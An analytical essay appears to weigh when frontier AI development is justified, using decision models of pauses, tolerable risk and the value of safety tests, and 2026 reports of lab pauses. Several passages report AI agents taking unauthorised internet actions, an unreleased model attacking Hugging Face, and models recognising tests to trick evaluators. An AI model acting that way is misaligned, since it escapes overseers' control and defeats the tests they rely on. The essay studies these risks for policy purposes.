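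Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

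Keeping both promises also requires computing power for development. Gan's solution is to learn first, by putting all the laboratory's computing power into safety research for 12 months and building nothing stronger in that time. The laboratory's computing power quadruples during the year, so development that would have taken half of it at full speed then takes an eighth. The rest goes to safety research.

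This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly that level, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. (The 75% applies at the assumed productivity. With less productive research, full speed would be more dangerous still.)

Customers get nothing for 30 months under this policy, so they lose all the services they would have had in the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13% of the services' value, because computing power grows so quickly that most of that value comes later.

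| Productivity of safety research (Gan's assumption = 1) | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No rule keeps both promises |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Learn for 12 months, with an 8% risk and a loss of 13% of five-year services |
| 1 | Learn for 7.5 months, with an 8% risk and a loss of 4.1% of five-year services |

If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares of computing power raise the risk by about five percentage points. An early pause would still lower the risk by nearly five points, because the laboratory would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But this reduction depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast makes each month's steps only twice as dangerous.

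#### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from researchers at the AI Futures Project, who gave them "for the sake of example". They supposed that full speed would carry a 75% risk and that a good system of risk assessments could reduce it to about 40%. Gan treats that system as if it were a 12-month pause at the start. He calculates that, to lower the risk that far, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger, a rate nobody has measured.

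If the example had used 60% instead of 40%, the same method would put productivity at a little over 0.4 on Gan's scale, and no rule could meet both guarantees. Reasonable guesses vary by more than this, so the choice of guess can change the result from comfortably achievable to impossible.

The productivity needed to keep both promises doesn't change when Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and lowers the ceiling in proportion.

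Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rule. Over 30 months, computing power would grow 32-fold while the laboratory had no customers, and it is hard to see who would pay for this growth. The version with 7.5 months of learning is more believable because customers get almost 39% of the computing power once development resumes.

Even so, the model can help identify what information would be worth having. The promise reduces five-year services by 13% if the regulator can rule out only productivity below 0.69, but by 4.1% if she can rule out anything below 1. Researchers could start measuring how much a month of safety work reduces misbehaviour in existing models, though they would also need to know how well the improvement carries over to stronger ones.

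### Should the pause come early or late?

The researchers at the AI Futures Project care most about slowing down late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment research. Belrose similarly argues that researchers need stronger models to study. In Gan's main scenario, however, a 12-month pause for safety research at the very beginning reduces the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Knowledge gained early makes every later model safer, while a late pause means spending a year with a model that is already dangerous.

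Gan then changes two assumptions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best time to start the pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the final model, the best time moves to about the second month, but the delay gains almost nothing. If both are true, the best time is month nine, and the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

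So the fact that stronger models are better to study justifies building them before pausing only if early findings also go out of date. Even when both conditions hold in Gan's model, developing first lowers the risk by only three points.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a stronger case for developing first. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach highly capable AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can test the actual system, so a month spent studying it would be worth much more than a month spent studying its predecessors.

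One of his models includes safety tests. The developer doesn't know whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. The developer should deploy early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of choosing a date in advance.

But in Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe can happen only when the system is deployed, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model. Gan includes the danger before deployment, which is one reason an early pause does better in Gan's main scenario.

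### How much risk would be worth taking?

Bostrom also asks how high the risk can be before people should refuse to deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares the choice to a patient deciding on risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have on average about 40 more years to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, he estimates, they might live another 1,400. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

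1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1%

If it extended their lives by only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40 / 60 = 33.3%.

Waiting for a safer launch may still be better. Suppose the risk is 20% now and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. After a year, the chance of success has risen from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%, but about 2.5% of people have died in the meantime. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If safety research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best even at a 50% risk, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

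Growiec and Prettner arrive at a limit of 0.28%. (One sentence in their paper has 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028.) They imagine a planner who acts for humanity and can raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year by building an AI that might immediately kill everyone. Their limit, like Bostrom's, is one minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value if the AI turns out well. That ratio is 3% for Bostrom and 99.7% for Growiec and Prettner.

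Discounting explains part of the gap. Bostrom's simplest calculation gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as one today, while Growiec and Prettner discount the future by 3% a year. At that rate, Bostrom's limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

Most of the remaining difference between Bostrom's analysis and Growiec and Prettner's comes from how they treat people who are not yet born. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so new births don't offset deaths. Growiec and Prettner count humanity as a whole, in which new people replace those who die. If the replacements matter just as much, longer lives add nothing to the total, and the only gain from AI is that people become richer. As in Anscombe's model of clinical trials, the result depends on which people the horizon includes.

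Their planner gives little weight to distant generations, so concern for them doesn't explain the low limit. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 196 years from now counts for only 0.28% as much as a year today. In the same scenario, the planner would even accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years later.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people gain from becoming richer. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that the benefit of extra income levels off at a fixed maximum, which gives a limit of 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if the benefit grows without bound but ever more slowly (logarithmic utility), and falls to about 0.001% if the benefit levels off faster than they assume.

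Another problem is that the formula gives 0.28% only if people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive, which would mean that someone who spends $47,000 a year could live on $1. At that level of consumption, today's planner has almost nothing to gain from growth. If people consume 50 times what they need, which seems more realistic, the formula gives a limit of about 9%. That is still far below Bostrom's figure, but it makes Growiec and Prettner's conclusion much less extreme.

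Both calculations leave out something important. Bostrom sets aside future generations. When a critic worried that people would quote *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in support of speeding up, he replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not endorse this view all things considered. Growiec and Prettner assume that humanity faces no risk of extinction without advanced AI. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity's survival that a safe AI might remove. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

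Bostrom points out that, among people alive today, the old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while the young and comfortable can more easily wait for better safety research. A 10% risk might therefore be worth taking for a dying patient but not for her grandchildren.

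## When does the information argument for frontier development hold, and when does it fail?

People who disagree about how much risk AI is worth can still ask what one more experiment would be worth. Suppose a developer could build one more generation of models, test it, and only then decide whether to go on to very powerful AI. An example with invented numbers shows how much risk the developer could justify taking to build and test that generation.

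### What one more generation is worth

Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, in which case continuing to very powerful AI is worth +1, and a 30% chance that it is hard, in which case continuing leads to a catastrophe worth −5. Stopping is worth 0. Suppose also, for now, that there is only one developer, so if it stops, development stops everywhere.

Continuing without learning more has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the developer should stop. If the next generation revealed for certain whether alignment was easy, the developer would continue only if alignment was easy, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The expected value of perfect information is therefore 0.7.

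The next generation might itself cause a catastrophe before anyone learned anything from it. If the probability of this is r and the loss is again 5, the generation is worth building as long as

0.7 × (1 − r) − 5 × r > 0

so r has to be below about 12%.

No real test is perfect. Suppose the new model passes 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 40% of the time if it is hard. There is then a 63% chance that alignment is easy and the model passes, and a 12% chance that alignment is hard and the model passes anyway. Going on after a pass and stopping after a failure is worth

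0.63 × 1 − 0.12 × 5 = 0.03

and the tolerable risk falls from 12% to about 0.6%.

The drop is so large because a pass barely justifies going on. With these values, the developer should go on only if it is more than 83% sure that alignment is easy, and a pass raises its confidence from 70% to 84%. If the loss from a catastrophe were 6 instead of 5, the developer should stop whatever the result, so the test would have no value.

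The prior matters just as much.

| Probability that alignment is easy | Best choice without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 0 |
| 70% | Stop | 0.03 |
| 80% | Stop | 0.32 |
| 90% | Go on | 0.21 |
| 98% | Go on | 0 |

A developer that starts below about 69% should stop even after a pass, and one that starts above about 97% should go on even after a failure. Uncertainty alone is therefore not enough to justify the experiment. In the earlier drug example, a trial that began at 50% involved no expected loss for its participants. Here, a developer that starts at 50% has no use for the test, because a catastrophe would do so much more harm than success would do good.

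### Would a bad result stop development?

So far the developer has always stopped after a failure. Suppose it stops only half the time. There is a 7% chance that alignment is easy and the model fails, and an 18% chance that alignment is hard and the model fails. Going on after half of these failures adds

0.5 × (0.07 × 1 − 0.18 × 5) = −0.415

which brings the total to about −0.39. The developer would have done much better to stop at once. To break even with this test, it would have to stop after more than 96% of failures. Even a perfect test would be worth slightly less than nothing if the developer ignored half of the bad results, since 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 = −0.05.

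Laboratories did hold back several times in 2026. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. According to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026), Anthropic had earlier suggested that its guardrails would make a pause unnecessary. In these cases a bad result changed a decision, but only for some training and for a limited time.

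In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

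He has a point, and the delay is good evidence that a company will give up time in a close race. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do after a failed test, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is also far short of stopping. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to show it too.

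OpenAI's leaders have also mostly asked for limits that would bind everyone. Three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In November he proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on safeguards before each step up in intelligence.

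Some people who work on these models doubt that their employers will stop. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some insiders thought companies should stop training new models, and employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Anonymous fears are weak evidence about what executives will do, but even a small doubt matters in the example, because ignoring one failure in 25 is enough to eliminate the test's value.

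After a failed test, a developer can usually correct the problem and test again, rather than stop for good or carry on regardless. This is sensible if the correction works. But if it changes nothing and the second test is independent of the first, the chance of passing at least once is 99% if alignment is easy and 64% if it is hard. The plan is then worth 0.7 × 0.99 − 0.3 × 0.64 × 5 = −0.27. Clinical trials have the same problem when statisticians look repeatedly at interim results. Developers would need to show that they had fixed the cause of a failure, preferably with a test not previously used on the model.

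### Can the test tell easy from hard?

The example's test has almost no margin for error. If hard cases passed 42% of the time instead of 40%, the test would be worth nothing. If they passed only 20% of the time, it would be worth 0.33, eleven times its original value, and the tolerable risk would rise to about 6%. Reducing false alarms helps much less, since raising the pass rate for easy cases from 90% to 95% increases the test's value only to 0.065.

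As models learn to recognise tests and reason without writing anything down, a misaligned model becomes more likely to pass safety tests. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter until they surpass people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Developers could therefore learn less from building the next model and testing it with today's methods than they learned from doing the same a generation earlier.

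The best reply is that failures remain informative even when passes are not. In the example, a failure lowers the probability that alignment is easy from 70% to 28%, and a company cannot easily explain away an attack on somebody else's computers. But a failure is useful only to a developer that would otherwise have continued. A developer that puts the probability at 70% would have stopped anyway, so it can gain only from a pass. Today's companies intend to continue, so bad news is the most valuable thing they could learn, provided they act on it.

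### Could researchers learn the same thing more cheaply?

The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on human beings, permits an experiment on people only if there is no other way to get the knowledge. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) applies a similar rule to technology. Under this rule, developers should exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about a risky technology, such as laboratory and field tests, before introducing it into society.

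Safer research can be worth doing first even if it cannot replace building the new model. Suppose researchers could run a test on existing models that was exactly as accurate as the one in the example but carried no risk. The models would fail the test in a quarter of cases, and the researchers would then not build the next generation. After a pass, they would be 84% sure that alignment was easy. Testing the next generation as well would then be worth about 0.4, and they could tolerate a risk of about 7% from building it, instead of 0.6%.

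This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes.

In September 2026, Amodei called current models an almost endless source of insight. He seems to accept that researchers can still learn a great deal from studying them, which is cheaper than building new ones. Pachocki gives the best defense of building new models, which is that concrete progress on alignment has usually been tied to progress in AI generally. Reading a model's chain of thought, for instance, became possible only because OpenAI had built reasoning models. He is right that a new kind of model can make previously impossible research possible. But to justify building the next one now, a developer would have to name the question it expects to answer and explain why studying existing models cannot answer it.

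### Could the experiment do the damage itself?

The tolerable risk of 0.6% covers any catastrophe while the company trains, tests and uses the new generation. A cap of 1% a month, like the one the AI Futures Project discussed, would allow that much risk in less than three weeks. The tolerable overall risk rises slightly, to 1%, if only misaligned models are dangerous and a catastrophe during the experiment can happen only when alignment is hard. This is because some of the cases in which the experiment goes wrong would have ended in catastrophe anyway.

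Nobody has shown that the real figure is this low. According to the people Mills interviewed, the strongest internal models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

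On the other hand, the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, did little economic damage, and taught people a great deal. A defender of frontier development can say that if companies increase capability in small steps, they will have minor accidents that warn them of major ones. This is a good argument for small steps, but it holds only if the warnings come while people can still respond, and the time between steps is shrinking as AI does more of the development work.

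#### Does going on make it harder to stop?

In 1980 the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling new technology. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't yet know its effects. By the time they know, society may depend on it too much to change it. An experiment meant to inform a decision can create this dependence, leaving people unable to act on what they learn.

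Each new generation of AI brings in customers and revenue, and Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei called the money to be made from AI a trap. He thought AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to impose any restraint on it. In the example, the test loses all its value if building the new generation lowers the chance of stopping after a failure from 100% to 96%.

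Experience with AI could also make people more willing to restrain it, and the defender of frontier development has some evidence for this. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the 2023 open letter did not lead to a pause. However, the incidents of 2026 led companies to halt some training and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. Perhaps people will restrain AI only after seeing it misbehave. Even so, they have so far slowed it only briefly, and at a time when they depend on it less than they probably will later.

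### What if rivals would go on anyway?

In the example so far, one developer can stop everyone. Suppose instead that its rivals would go on to build very powerful AI whatever it did, with the same 70% chance of success. If the developer stops now, the outcome is worth −0.8 instead of 0.

This changes the verdict on the developer that seemed reckless. Suppose it builds the next generation and publishes the result, and a failed test has a 50% chance of persuading everyone to stop. The outcome is still worth −0.39, but that is now about 0.42 better than if the developer stopped alone. The next generation would be worth building even if it carried a risk of up to 9%.

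This is probably the strongest defence of frontier development as a source of information, but it depends on how rivals respond to that information. The value of the test is 0.83 multiplied by the chance that a failure stops everyone, so the test has no value if a failure would convince none of them. A company that kept a bad result to itself would lose most of this defence, as would one whose rivals had reason to suspect it of exaggerating the danger to hold them back. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* describes sceptics who already see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy.

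The defence also assumes that rivals would move just as fast without the developer. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can make up for this by setting an example on safety that recruits and customers then push other companies to copy, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place. His objection seems right as far as information is concerned, because a company can publish a convincing safety result without having the most capable model, unless the result concerns something only that model can do.

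If every company reasons this way, each is correct that the others would continue, but together they get −0.39 instead of the 0 they would get by agreeing to stop. The argument may therefore excuse a single company while also showing why the companies need an agreement. It is much weaker for a company that could help bring about an agreement but does not try.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

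A drug trial is easier to justify the more patients come after it, because they can take the old treatment if the new one turns out badly. Counting more people doesn't help justify frontier development, because a large enough catastrophe would harm them all. Doubling the number of people affected doubles both the gain of 1 and the loss of 5, so the tolerable risk stays at 0.6%.

The comparison with clinical trials holds better when harms are limited. If a model damages some companies' computers, everyone else can learn from the incident, much as later patients benefit from a trial. A developer that could show its next model could do nothing worse would have a case close to the medical one.

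#### Nobody asked the participants

Some engineers and philosophers have long regarded introducing a new technology as an experiment on society, because many of its effects become known only once it is used. In 1983 Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that such experiments need the informed consent of the people they affect.

van de Poel thinks this asks for too much. Developers often cannot identify everyone at risk, and if they could, a single person could veto a technology that would benefit millions. People also cannot give informed consent to dangers nobody has discovered yet. Clinical trials have less trouble with this because their risks mostly fall on individuals, whereas the risk of an exploding chemical plant falls on a whole neighbourhood.

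He therefore adapted the rules of three research ethics codes, including the Nuremberg Code, into 16 conditions for experimental technologies. He replaces individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies, and adds conditions to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people. Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) have built on his framework for AI and robots in workplaces such as warehouses. An employer can consult the workers and remove a robot, which is much harder to imagine for a model that escapes its developer's control.

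| van de Poel's condition | Frontier development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Doubtful, since existing models still have much to teach |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Temporary pauses and a six-week delay |
| Containment of risks | Agents have broken out of test environments |
| Approval by democratic bodies | Amodei and Pachocki both want binding rules |
| People can withdraw | Impossible for a risk that everyone shares |
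| Harm is reversible, or victims get compensation | True of incidents so far, but not of a permanent loss of control |

van de Poel does not intend his conditions as a checklist, and thinks strong moral reasons can override any of them. A defender could say that the need to protect people from other developers' AI is such a reason. But someone other than the developer should decide whether it is strong enough.

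National approval would still leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries. Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty about its size. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, a government should not simply leave the decision to the companies based in its country.

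Because the people exposed to the risk also stand to benefit, anyone who accepts the numbers in the example can expect a small gain from the experiment, which could then satisfy even the strict rule that no participant may expect to lose. But someone who thinks there is only a 60% chance that alignment is easy would put the experiment's expected value at −0.26. The developer would be risking her life based on a probability she has good reason to reject.

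van de Poel also deliberately avoids requiring that benefits outweigh risks, because this takes more accurate knowledge than anyone has about an experimental technology. He asks only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, and relies on monitoring, gradual scaling and the ability to stop. This is a fair warning about the example, in which a pass rate of 40% gives a positive answer and one of 43% a negative one. The calculation can show which assumptions a defence depends on, but it would be a poor basis for a licence to build.

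#### The experimenter has a stake in the result

Sponsors of medical trials have financial interests, so regulators and ethics committees have the power to stop a trial. An AI company, by contrast, may both run the experiment and decide what the results mean. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that traditional experiments assume the experimenter stands outside the system and can control it from there, and that this assumption fails for technologies that depend on laws and on the people who operate them. The assumption clearly fails for a laboratory that has competitors and uses its own models to build the next ones.

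Profit does not always favour speed. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record 11 days before Amodei announced the delay, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. Investors may think safety is good for business, or that six weeks hardly matters. In either case, the rise is weak evidence of how they would react if a company gave up its next model altogether.

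### What would a developer have to publish?

Outsiders cannot check the claim that a new model is worth its risk if the developer keeps its reasoning private. To check it, they would need a prior, predictions, stopping thresholds and an independent judge, all settled before training begins.

| What to publish | In the example | Closest thing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 70% that alignment is easy | Amodei's stated belief that people can build AI safely |
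| Predictions | Pass rates of 90% if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard | Amodei's warning about a botnet within 6 to 12 months |
| Stopping threshold | Stop unless at least 83% sure that alignment is easy | Amodei's statement that Anthropic could wait longer if it is not satisfied by January |
| Independent judge | Someone else decides whether the model passed | Evaluators working inside Anthropic |

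The prior should come with a definition of "easy", since two people can give the same number and mean different things by it. A company that thinks any figure would be a guess could publish a range instead and show whether its decision would change within it. Readers who put the probability below 69% would see that no result from the test in the example could justify going on.

The developer should predict how the new model is likely to behave if alignment is easy and if it is hard, for example a 90% pass rate on a test in the first case and 40% in the second. One result cannot show whether those estimates were good, but a record over several generations could. The developer should also estimate the risk from the new generation itself and explain what the company could still learn from existing models. It can publish all this without making the tests useless if it announces the pass mark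 but keeps the questions secret, so that neither its staff nor its models can prepare for them.

A stopping threshold has to specify what happens after a failure, including how many more attempts the model gets and what counts as a correction. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date, but Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki's proposed limits would use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared standard. Perplexity is much easier to check than satisfaction, but it mainly tracks how capable a model is. A company could therefore use it to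 decide when to stop and test for alignment, but not to determine whether the model had passed.

Both companies' leaders accept that outsiders should have some power over the decision. Amodei wants the law to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. Pachocki wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards for continued development. The evaluators at Anthropic are a start, though Amodei's description of their role does not include deciding whether training may continue.

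The value of the experiment depends heavily on who judges the results. Suppose a company with a product to sell interprets borderline results a little generously, so that its model passes 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 55% of the time if it is hard. The experiment's value then falls from 0.03 to −0.16, even if the company stops after every result it still calls a failure.
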